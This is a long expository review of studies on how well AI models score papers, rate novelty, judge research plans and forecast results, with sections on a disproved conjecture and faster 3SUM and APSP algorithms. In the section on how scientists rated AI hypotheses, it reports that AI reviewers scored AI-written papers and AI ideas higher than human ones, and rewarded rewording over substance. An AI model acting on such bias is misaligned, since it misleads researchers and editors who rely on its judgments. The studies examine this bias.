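In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) collected 28,033 papers from OpenReview, a site where conferences publish their reviews, and had nine open-weight models score papers from 1 to 10. For papers with enough citation data, they compared both sets of scores, human and model, with the disruption index, which is high when later work cites a paper but not its sources. The correlation was −0.09 for human reviewers and −0.21 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the most negative result among the models.

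Both the humans and the model therefore gave slightly lower scores to more disruptive papers, and this tendency was stronger in the model. Disruptiveness was associated with only about 4% of the variation in the model's scores and under 1% of the variation in the humans' scores (the squares of the correlations). The sample could also have distorted both figures, because it consisted of papers that either became highly cited or impressed human reviewers. Huang's study of a single conference found no relationship between human scores and a newer measure of disruptiveness.

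The paper appeared in December 2025, so its models are at least a year old, and none was the best available at the time. Akella lists affiliations with two companies, AllSci Corp and Sunwater Capital, and with Northwestern University. The co-authors work at universities.

Another result in the same paper seems to point the other way. AI scores rose slightly with a measure of novelty based on unusual combinations of earlier work (correlations of about 0.04 to 0.10), while human scores fell (−0.10). However, AI scores also rose with conventionality and human scores fell with it, which is odd if novelty and conventionality are near opposites. In the usual version of this novelty measure, unusual combinations get low numbers. If Akella and colleagues kept that scale, the models gave higher scores to familiar combinations and the humans gave higher scores to unusual ones. The result is too ambiguous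 to support either side.

A small grant study suggests that models reward novelty less than people do. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 139 Austrian proposals in which human judges were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as more novel, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was not. Not favouring novelty is less serious than penalising it, but either would hurt a proposal that needs an enthusiastic supporter.

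The clearest penalty is for a different kind of paper, one that mainly exposes failures or risks, such as an audit for bias or an attack on a model's safeguards. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which a model plays the reviewers, the authors who reply to them and the chair who sums up. It paired each paper exposing failures with one that proposed a new method and had the same score from human reviewers. On a 10-point scale, the papers exposing failures scored 0.48 points lower than their counterparts with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.31 lower with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These results come from a later version of the study, which used models from 2026.

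Revising the papers to answer the AI's criticisms did not help. GPT-5.5 gave one group of such papers an average of 5.00 before revision and 4.75 after five revisions. Real reviewers had given them averages between 4.5 and 6.5, and the conference had accepted several. Li and colleagues suspect that training models to prefer positive answers causes the gap, but they did not test this. They also noticed the pattern in papers that kept failing in their own simulation, so a test on a fresh set of papers would be more convincing.

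A paper about failures can be conventional, and specialists may agree with all of it, but science relies on such papers to correct mistakes. Robert Wood's letter about N-rays reported only that an effect was missing, and a judge with this habit might well have preferred one of the many papers supporting the rays.

### Middling scores for nearly everything

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) provides more evidence that models compress their scores. Schopf and Färber built a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They kept only papers whose reviewers largely agreed about novelty, and converted the reviewers' average scores to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). Seven models, including GPT-5, then rated 277 of the ideas after seeing summaries of related work.

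The main measure was F1, which combines precision (P), the share of a model's answers in a category that are correct, with recall (R), the share of that category's ideas that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

All seven models had an F1 of zero for "not novel", so none of them correctly identified any such idea. Only 15 of the 277 ideas belonged in that category, but the models did almost as badly in the top category, which had 34. Most of their answers were 3 or 4.

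GPT-5 missed the human score by 0.93 points on average, as good a result as any of the seven. But the human scores also cluster in the middle, and the published counts imply that a judge who gave every idea a 3 without reading it would have missed by only 0.86 points. An evaluation that reported only the average error would therefore rank that judge slightly above GPT-5.

The wording of the scale may explain part of the failure. A score of 1 meant that all aspects of the idea already exist in prior work, which is literally true of hardly any conference submission. The reviewers never used this scale, because Schopf and Färber created it afterwards by dividing up averages. A model that applied the definition literally would rarely give a 1, but this can't explain why the models also avoided 5.

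Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) repeated the test in *Think-Probe-Respond* with six models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Five again failed to identify any "not novel" idea, while Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used both ends of the scale correctly. The models' written explanations covered most of the points human reviewers had made, so the researchers argue that a model's reasoning often supports a clearer verdict than the score it gives.

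To test this, Schopf and colleagues had smaller open models reason about an idea in words, without giving a number. They then fed the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning to a simple statistical classifier trained on 1,104 other ideas to predict the human score. This method beat the best alternative by 22.3% on average and produced more extreme scores. They conclude that the models internally represent how novel an idea is, but that the scores they state are too cautious.

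That conclusion goes a bit further than the results. The classifier learned from human scores, so it may have picked up other features that go with high scores, such as a fashionable topic, instead of the model's own belief. The improvement also started from a very low level. The best of the six models in the ordinary test had an F1 of 17.1 out of 100, averaged over the five categories, and the best F1 with the classifier was 25.2. Guessing at random, in proportion to how common each score is, would give about 20, although the guesses would be further off on average.

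Models do better when they have to choose between two answers and the ideas are further apart. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) used ICLR submissions from the top and bottom tenth of their research areas. It kept only those where most reviewers praised the originality and none disputed it, or where most disputed it and none praised it. When asked whether each idea was novel enough for a leading conference, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an average F1 of 80.5. So a model that never uses the bottom of a five-point scale may still tell an original idea from a stale one when it has to choose between the two.

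But the verdicts depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question. In another part of the study, judges had to pick the more novel of two ideas, one from a highly rated human paper and the other from an older AI model. In one version of the instructions, the researchers told the judges that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When they removed that information and asked only which idea was novel, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 points, to below 50%, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair cannot both be correct, so the model made mistakes on those pairs whether or not the reviewers were right about novelty.

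Letting the judges search for related papers helped little. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which the search results had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, a model had called a combination of two concepts novel, as the human reviewers had. After reading one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. In another, a model came to judge a routine idea novel because none of the retrieved papers matched it exactly. Ten cases can't show how common either error is, but the first would be serious for unconventional ideas, since many of them are made of familiar parts.

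Instructions can also reduce the compression, at least in some models. Akella and colleagues found that AI scores were 3 to 5 points too high, with the largest errors on the papers humans rated lowest. When they added detailed scoring guidance and let gpt-oss-120b reason for longer, its average error on 339 papers fell from 1.88 points to 1.13. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which one helped.

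### How scientists rated AI hypotheses

In the largest study of AI research ideas, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge AI hypotheses on their own subjects. They extracted the central puzzle from each paper and gave it to 26 models, which proposed hypotheses without access to the paper's own. Each scientist then rated five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. 6,749 scientists took part, and removing careless answers left 25,139 sets of ratings.

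A null hypothesis predicts that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Human authors made one their main prediction in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null hypothesis, no model did. Letting the models search the web or read the paper's introduction made little difference. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the authors may have had unpublished results that suggested there was nothing to find.

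This is probably the study's best evidence that models favor what people expect. If most specialists believe in an effect, proposing that it doesn't exist is unconventional, and models seldom do it. Part of the reason is likely that scientists publish few null results, so few appear in the models' training data. But human authors propose a null hypothesis in fewer than 1% of papers, so even a model that never proposed one would differ from them on very few papers.

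The variety of the hypotheses is evidence against a general pull toward the same ideas. Bao and colleagues measured variety by how similar the texts were in meaning. Models that answer immediately tended to propose similar hypotheses to one another, but hypotheses from models that reason before answering did not differ significantly in variety from the human authors'. Varied hypotheses are not necessarily unconventional, since a hundred different hypotheses could all be acceptable to most specialists.

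The team also had three AI systems rate the hypotheses on a 9-point scale, with the same instructions as the scientists. The systems' ratings clustered in the upper middle, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Telling the systems to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33. No system's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any question. When models had to compare two hypotheses directly, which removes the safe middle score, they agreed with the scientists only 53% to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the clustered ratings were hiding little ability to judge these hypotheses.

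AI judges also rated ideas from AI models as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI ideas an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. A simple penalty for novelty doesn't easily explain these ratings, because the judges were evidently trying to reward it. Such judging could still put a human with an original idea at a disadvantage against AI proposals that sound newer. The scientists did not rate the authors' hypotheses alongside the AI ones, so the study can't show which were really more novel.

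Two other studies found a similar preference. In Li and colleagues' simulation, AI reviewers scored AI-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than human papers on the same topics. When human readers examined the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, without knowing who had written the papers, they preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 scored student proposals written with AI help 0.18 points higher for overall quality on a 5-point scale, while human reviewers saw almost no difference. That study was small, and the contrast between GPT-4.1 and the human reviewers was not statistically significant.

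Some of the preference for familiar ideas comes from scientists themselves. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended most on how likely it was to be true, which had well over twice the weight of novelty. They were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. So even if models offered a wide range of ideas, research could narrow because people chose the safe ones. Choosing safe ideas is reasonable for someone deciding how to spend the next two years, but a model trained on these choices would learn to recommend safe ideas.

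The researchers trained a model on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it correctly predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would call more novel 69% of the time. Conference reviewers agreed with one another on 61% of comparisons, but they were comparing whole papers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Of the judges in the study, the trained model was the best at predicting expert opinion, which is what an unconventional idea goes against.

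### Does AI feedback make proposals more ordinary?

Scores and hypotheses show which ideas a model favours, but not how a proposal changes when its author follows the model's advice. A model might give a strange idea a fair score and then recommend removing whatever made it strange. To test for this, researchers would have to compare proposals before and after AI feedback to see whether they moved toward the views of most specialists. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, though several studies come close.

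Chen and colleagues' study has the most useful comparison. Thirty-five student teams, some working with AI, wrote one-page proposals about language technology and revised them a week later. Human reviewers rated both versions. The average novelty rating rose by 0.21 points on a 5-point scale, whereas a drift toward ordinary ideas would have lowered it. The rise was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of qualities tested, and the average combines teams with and without AI.

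Overall quality improved by 0.13 points for teams with AI and 0.24 for teams without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The two kinds of team also worked on different questions in all but one case, so even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to AI. A rise in rated novelty doesn't rule out a drift toward consensus. Reviewers might well rate a proposal as more novel if a student added a clever new technique but dropped a claim that specialists would dispute.

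*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which researchers gave AI feedback to randomly chosen preprint authors. Those who received it posted revised versions slightly more often over the next month. The researchers classified the edits as changes of substance or of language and formatting. They could also have checked whether the substantive changes made the papers' claims more conventional, but the published measures cover how much authors revised.

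In the *LLM-REVal* simulation, Li and colleagues had a model revise weak papers in response to AI reviews. GPT-5.5's average score for the human-written papers rose from 4.99 to 5.29. People checked 174 criticisms that no longer appeared in the new reviews and found that the revisions had addressed 81 of them, or 47%. In a separate test, the researchers had a model rewrite 40% of each paper without changing its content, and the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. A higher score after AI revision can therefore come from a correction or from wording that AI reviewers score higher.

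*PRIME* (2026) goes further and puts AI-generated ideas through 20 rounds of feedback and revision. It tries to choose which criticism to act on at each step, and it usually scores higher on benchmarks than a method that treats all feedback alike. Experiments like this could reveal a drift toward consensus, since any drift should show up over 20 rounds. But the researchers recorded quality scores, which could rise whether the ideas were getting better or just more conventional.

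Moving a proposal toward the consensus can improve it. In 1915, a good adviser would have told Alfred Wegener to drop the tidal forces, which were far too weak to move continents, and to rest his case on the fossils and rocks. A bad adviser would have had him give up his correct claim, that the continents move, and write about land bridges instead. Geologists would have welcomed either revision, and a measure of distance from consensus would count both as drift. Any test therefore has to check which claims the assistant removed and whether they were wrong.

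### When authors write for AI reviewers

Even a small bias in scoring could have large effects if authors start to write for it. Liu and colleagues explore this with a mathematical model in which authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to get accepted, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick checks of superficial signs. People or AI systems could fill either role.

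Let x be the share of authors who write for acceptance and y the share of reviews that are quick. The extra reward for writing for acceptance is α + βy, and the extra reward for reviewing quickly is γ + κx. Each practice spreads when it pays better than the alternative:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(α + βy)

dy/dt = ρy(1 − y)(γ + κx)

Here ρ is how fast reviewers adapt compared with authors. If β and κ are positive, each practice makes the other more attractive. Quick reviews reward papers that look right, and a large number of such papers leaves reviewers less time for each one.

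Suppose α and γ are both −1 and β and κ are both 2. Writing for acceptance is then worthwhile only if more than half of reviews are quick, and quick reviewing is worthwhile only if more than half of authors write for acceptance. If both shares start at 70%, they grow until nobody explores or checks carefully, whereas if both start at 30%, they shrink to almost nothing. A community can therefore get stuck in the worse state even though everyone in it acts sensibly. A small, temporary reform that cuts the shares from 70% to 60% will fail, because both are still above half and will rise again once it ends.

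These numbers are invented, and Liu and colleagues also present theirs as illustrations, not as a forecast for any conference. The model assumes that quick reviewing gives work written for acceptance an extra advantage. The evidence for that assumption is mixed, since AI reviewers reward polish but have shown only a weak bias against disruptive papers. Work written for acceptance also needn't be conventional. If AI reviewers overrate ideas that sound novel, authors could write many papers around those instead.

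### Could AI review be more open than human review?

Some researchers expect AI to help unconventional work. In *AI as a Tool to Counteract Anti-Innovative Scientific Systems*, Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega (2026) point out that a model has no career to protect and no rival theory of its own. They propose having it score soundness, originality and long-term potential separately. An editor could then flag a paper with modest evidence and a very original idea as high-risk but worth considering, even if a single overall score would have ruled it out. The researchers offer no data, and accept that a model trained mostly on mainstream journals could automate the conservatism they want to reduce.

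Scoring originality separately would address a problem seen in the grant experiments, where human reviewers seemed to give no credit for innovation when they saw a risk in the method. A reader could fairly have scored Marshall and Warren's early work high for originality and middling for proof of causation.

Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers can handle individual parts of reviewing. *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI reviewing systems with human reviewers on 600 papers from three machine-learning conferences. One AI system found more of the critical flaws than the humans did, and another matched or beat them at making claims about novelty that earlier papers support. No system was best at everything. Only the human reviewers' scores differed between accepted and rejected papers, but this comparison is unfair to the AI systems because the human scores had helped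 decide which papers were accepted. Still, the AI systems' overall scores would have been little use for predicting those decisions.

Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega's other main proposal is to train models on papers that journals rejected but that later became influential. This would repeat the mistake of people who cite Wegener, because it leaves out the rejected ideas that were wrong. A model trained only on the vindicated papers would approve more unconventional ideas without getting better at telling which ones are correct. Developers would also need to train it on a representative sample of the failures.

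A developer can change a model's habits faster than a journal can change its reviewers'. But a model may be too easy to change if deleting one sentence can reverse half of an AI judge's verdicts. An editor who relied on a separate originality score would first have to check that rewording the instructions didn't change the score much.

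## Can AI assistants judge an idea before it is tested?

A model that rates novelty well may still be a poor guide to which ideas deserve a year's effort, because an original idea can be badly planned or not work. Someone with an untested idea needs to know whether the planned experiments could show if it is right, and how likely it is to succeed. Most tests of these judgements use ideas from AI research, where papers and reviews are public and benchmarks give clear results.

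### Sound and unsound plans

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell sound research plans from unsound ones. The researchers began with 35,209 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR and kept 1,099 on which the reviewers were confident and largely agreed. The reviewers had rated the soundness of 641 as good and 458 as poor. The researchers dropped papers with scores in between, which makes the task easier than real reviewing. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results.

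"Sound" here means that the experiments could properly test a hypothesis, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Google's cold fusion programme, for instance, could have a sound plan for testing a claim that is probably false.

Under a standard prompt, the models approved an average of 91.8% of the sound plans and 74.0% of the unsound ones. Under a strict prompt to reject any plan that wasn't clearly rigorous, they approved only 36.2% of the sound plans and 19.9% of the unsound ones. These figures alone don't show whether the strict prompt improved the models' judgment or just made them harsher.

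A measure called d-prime (d′) can separate the two. Imagine that a judge forms an overall impression of each plan, and that the impressions of sound and unsound plans follow two bell curves of equal width. The judge approves every plan above some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′, and the two approval rates are enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(share of sound plans approved) − z(share of unsound plans approved)

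Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For the standard prompt, d′ is 1.392 − 0.643, or about 0.75. For the strict prompt, it is −0.353 − (−0.845), or about 0.49. Given one sound plan and one unsound one, a judge with a d′ of 0.75 would pick the sound plan about 70% of the time, and a judge with a d′ of 0.49 would pick it about 64% of the time.

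| Judge and prompt | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 0.75 |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | cannot be calculated |

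The strict prompt moved the threshold a long way without improving discrimination. The averages are only illustrative, because they mix models that judge well with models that judge badly, but the individual models follow the same pattern. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version rejected almost everything under the strict prompt. Among the other ten models, d′ fell in seven and hardly changed in three. Those seven may not have become worse at judging, since d′ also shifts with the threshold if the two curves have different widths.

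In the Qwen3.5 family, the model with 35 billion parameters was better at telling sound plans from unsound ones than the model with 2 billion (d′ was about 0.6 against 0.1), though it also had a lower threshold for approval. It approved 92.8% of the sound plans and 80.8% of the unsound ones, while the smaller model approved 71.8% and 69.0%. Ho and colleagues concluded from the higher approval rate for unsound plans that larger models become more permissive, but d′ shows that the larger model's discrimination improved too.

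ScholarEval searches the literature before scoring an idea from 0 to 10. With a cut-off of 8, it had a better F1 than either prompt on the same 350 plans because its errors were more evenly split between false approvals and false rejections. But its d′ was only about 0.2, compared with 0.6 for the standard prompt and 0.7 for the strict one. In this test, searching the literature did not help the system tell sound plans from unsound ones.

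The approval rates also show how much a verdict changes the odds that a plan is sound. Under the standard prompt, approval by Claude Opus 4.6 multiplies those odds by 97.2/71.8, or about 1.4, while rejection multiplies them by 2.8/28.2, or about a tenth. The author of a plan should therefore give little weight to a lenient model's praise but take its rejection seriously.

The reviewers' scores are an imperfect standard, because the reviewers had read the full papers and may have marked some down for disappointing results. Twelve machine-learning researchers therefore judged 327 of the plans, one researcher to each plan, using only the information the models had. The comparison suggests that the reviewers' scores understated the models' performance. Under the standard prompt, the models' average approval rates give a d′ of about 0.97 against the researchers' verdicts, compared with 0.58 against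 the reviewers' scores for the same plans.

The researchers were still better judges than the models. The published percentages imply that the researchers approved 58% of the plans that reviewers had rated sound and 8% of those rated unsound, for a d′ of about 1.6. On the same plans, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 1.3 under the standard prompt but only 0.7 under the strict one, where its threshold was closer to the researchers'. The comparison may favor the researchers, who probably learned the same conventions as the reviewers. Developers have since released stronger models.

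The models detect gross errors. When the team replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound plans with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. With subtler flaws, a model sometimes identifies the problem but gives it too little weight. For example, GPT-5.4 flagged that a plan for a supposedly more efficient method included no measure of efficiency, but approved the plan anyway. A model's list of flaws may therefore be more useful to a user than its verdict.

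### Predicting which of two ideas will work

BrainBench (2024) was an early test of prediction. Models saw a real neuroscience abstract and a copy with altered results, and had to pick the real one. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, considered this too easy because even a small model could score above 80% after extra training. The test also differs from real forecasting because one of the two texts contains the true result, and the rest of the abstract may hint at which version fits.

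In the researchers' own test, models read descriptions of two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards. Without seeing the results, they predicted which idea would win on more benchmarks. The ideas came from conference papers, and at least one in each of the 1,585 test pairs had appeared after the main model's training data ended. GPT-4.1 got about 51% right. After further training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, it got 77.0%.

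Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but their scoring was strict. They asked about each pair of ideas twice, with the order swapped, and counted the answer as wrong if the two replies disagreed. A judge who tossed a coin each time would score 25%, and one with consistent but baseless preferences would score 50%. The original GPT-4.1 may therefore have had some ability that the scoring missed because its answers were inconsistent.

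The comparison with people was much smaller. Twenty-five researchers in language processing judged 45 pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). A panel of the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, was right on 27. The system's seven-pair lead over the majority vote is encouraging but could be due in good part to luck, and the researchers spent only about nine minutes on each prediction.

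The individual researchers agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, not much more than the roughly 69% expected if five people each tossed a coin. So the experts mostly had no shared view of which ideas would work, rather than a shared but mistaken one.

A trained system could score well by using shortcuts, such as always choosing the newer or more complicated idea. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy depended little on which idea was newer, and fell little when they added the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea. They also had a language model propose hundreds of other shortcuts and kept 289 that applied to a reasonable share of the pairs. The system averaged 81.3% accuracy when a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it pointed to the wrong one. It apparently relied on shortcuts to some extent, especially by favouring complex or specialised ideas,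 but it usually got the answer right without them.

In a final test, the system predicted whether each of 33 unpublished ideas would beat an existing method, and 21 of its predictions were correct. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) showed that a much smaller model can learn the task. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, mostly in language processing. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from about chance to 77.1%. GPT-5, which had no special training, scored 61.1%.

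This advantage disappeared on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, with results from 2024 or later. The same trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, while the best version trained to explain its reasoning scored 49.1%. All three scores are well above the 25% that coin-tossing would give under this scoring. But much of what the model gained from training seems to have been knowledge about language processing in particular years, since the original test pairs covered the same period as the training pairs.

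Nearly all the trained models also favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. Mule and colleagues suggest that newer ideas are often stronger, which is true of leaderboards. One version justified its choices by calling an idea more recent, though the descriptions gave no dates. A model that learns which way a field is moving will usually be right, but it will probably underrate ideas from someone who thinks the field went wrong ten years ago.

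### Ratings before and after the work is done

Human ratings of untested ideas may be an even weaker guide. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 ideas to researchers, who spent about 100 hours carrying out each one. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote 19. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated them before the work began, and another group rated the finished projects.

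Before the ideas were tested, the AI ideas had a higher average rating for overall quality than the human ideas, 5.4 out of 10 against 4.6. Afterwards, the AI ideas averaged 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. For effectiveness, the AI ideas fell from 6.0 to 4.1 while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. The difference between the AI and human declines is statistically significant, but the human ideas' final lead is not significant when each project counts as one observation.

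The early ratings also did little to identify the better ideas within each group. The correlation between overall ratings before and after testing was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For excitement about the AI ideas it was −0.32, meaning that ideas rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting later, but with only 24 ideas a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The samples are too small to show that early ratings are worthless, and all the ideas were about ways of prompting language models. Still, it would be a mistake to treat reviewers' enthusiasm for an untested idea as a measure of whether it will work.

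The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before seeing results, they often assumed that a method would work and rated how interesting that would be. Afterwards, they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. The researchers had replaced the human-participant studies in some AI proposals with automatic scoring to save time and money, but removing the six affected ideas did not change the conclusions.

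An AI judge trained on ratings of proposals would learn from the first kind of review. Wen's and Mule's teams instead trained their systems on benchmark results, so the systems could learn where such enthusiasm is misplaced.

### Forecasts outside AI research

Predicting experiments in the natural sciences is harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to predict the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, from papers published after March 2025. The models could not search the web. Their accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%, and human experts were right about 20% of the time. A model that guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score about 10% to 13%.

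The experts were much better than the models at recognising which of their own predictions to trust. They rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment, and they were right about 5% of the time on the outcomes they rated lowest and about 80% on those they rated highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, so their confidence would have been little help to the engineer. The models were more accurate on outcomes that the experts considered predictable, so an expert could help decide when to rely on a model.

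More recent systems forecast public events about as well as professionals do. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

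Four individual professionals still ranked above every bot. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 finished about 12 points behind the professionals. Even so, the result shows that AI systems can now give useful probabilities for some uncertain events. Typical questions concern events such as how many cars a company will deliver in a quarter, for which past figures and news reports are a good guide. A new theory of the vacuum has no past figures to use, and we may not know whether it is correct for decades.

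### When the result surprises the field

A tie with professional forecasters also doesn't show how well the bots do when the professionals are wrong. For unconventional ideas, this matters more than average accuracy, because a judge who always agrees with the specialists can score well and still miss every result they didn't expect, as can the judge who rejects every proposal.

Accuracy on the surprises alone would be a bad measure too, because someone who always disagrees with the specialists would get every one right. Even an excellent judge would have given most of them a low probability beforehand. A fairer test would use many claims that specialists doubted and check whether the judge gave higher probabilities to the ones that turned out to be true. Nobody appears to have published such a test of AI forecasts of research results.

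The closest evidence comes from website design. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) is about predicting the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows visitors two versions of a page to see which does better. Fifteen experts largely agreed about which version would win, but they were right only 48.5% of the time. Their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases.

Combining opinions did not help because the experts made the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two of n judges is ρ, together they are worth about

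n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With 15 experts and a correlation of 0.54, this comes to 1.8, and even a thousand such experts would be worth less than two. The paper found the same problem with AI judges, whose 16 votes were worth about two independent ones. It attributes this to beliefs about good design that people and models share. Someone who takes an unconventional idea to five different chatbots may likewise get little more than one opinion.

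Website tests are an unusual case because the two versions often perform almost equally well, so even a well-informed judge would struggle to pick the better one. The outcomes were still somewhat predictable, since an AI judge that could decline to answer half of the time did better than chance on the rest.

Some evidence also suggests that research language models rate as improbable tends to surprise scientists. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) used several language models to measure the improbability of the abstracts of more than two million papers that appeared after the models' training. Papers that a panel of scientists called surprising were less probable, on average, than those the panel called unsurprising. The most improbable papers were unusually common among both the most celebrated and the most discounted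 work.

Zhang and Evans used small models that are now old, and did not ask them for forecasts. But an assistant that marks down ideas merely because it finds them improbable will mark down future breakthroughs as well as mistakes.

*SciPredict* could provide a first direct test. The human experts were wrong about roughly a fifth of the outcomes they considered most predictable. Sehwag and colleagues have released their data, so someone could check how often the models predicted these surprising results correctly.

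## What changes when a claim can be checked by proof or calculation?

In mathematics, a person with a surprising idea can sometimes also supply the test, whereas a forecaster has to judge the idea before anyone has tested it. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is false. The conjecture held that, for certain systems of polynomial formulas, other polynomial formulas could always recover the inputs from the outputs. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 had produced a counterexample 216 characters long. Regardless of who found it or how unlikely it seemed, anyone with algebra software can confirm that it satisfies the conjecture's condition and gives the same output for two different inputs.

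Most disputed claims are harder to check. In autumn 2026, AI systems also settled famous open questions with proofs that nobody could check at a glance. Two of these results help test whether a proof lets experts accept an implausible claim without trusting its source.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 2, 5, 9, for example, the first three do. One method is to take each pair and look up whether the list contains the number that would bring the total to zero. A list of n numbers has about n²/2 pairs, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the work. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook methods take about n³ steps for n points, so doubling the number of points multiplies the work by eight.

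For decades, researchers sped these methods up slightly without lowering the exponents. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount, and the APSP hypothesis was the same for an exponent of 3. Researchers had shown that a much faster algorithm for any of dozens of other problems would also give one for 3SUM or APSP, and took this as evidence that those other problems were hard too.

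In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save about 1% of the steps, and the algorithm's overheads would outweigh that saving. The result matters because the hypotheses had ruled out any reduction in the exponents, however small.

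The proof uses the links between problems in the opposite direction. Researchers already knew how to turn 3SUM and APSP into a question about multiplying two thin tables of numbers, one N-by-D and the other D-by-N. The full product has N² entries, but answering the question requires at most N²/√D of them. Computing those one at a time, at about D steps each, takes about N²√D steps, while fast multiplication produces the whole table in about N². The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is less than one step per entry of the full table. It follows Don Coppersmith's 1982 method of splitting the multiplication into smaller and smaller pieces, and it skips the pieces that no needed entry uses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed.

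Specialists had widely believed the hypotheses, but on thin evidence. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published two-year-old notes calling both "widely believed". His main reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. He had a better reason to believe the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, because a theorem shows that a fast algorithm for one particular problem would give fast algorithms for a huge class of others. He had no comparable theorem for 3SUM.

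There were also hints that the hypotheses might be false. Researchers had proved that any method limited to testing three of the numbers at a time needs about n² tests, but they later found a method that tests six at a time and needs not much more than n. This showed that the n² barrier depended on the kind of method. It did not refute the hypothesis, because it counted only the tests and not the method's other work.

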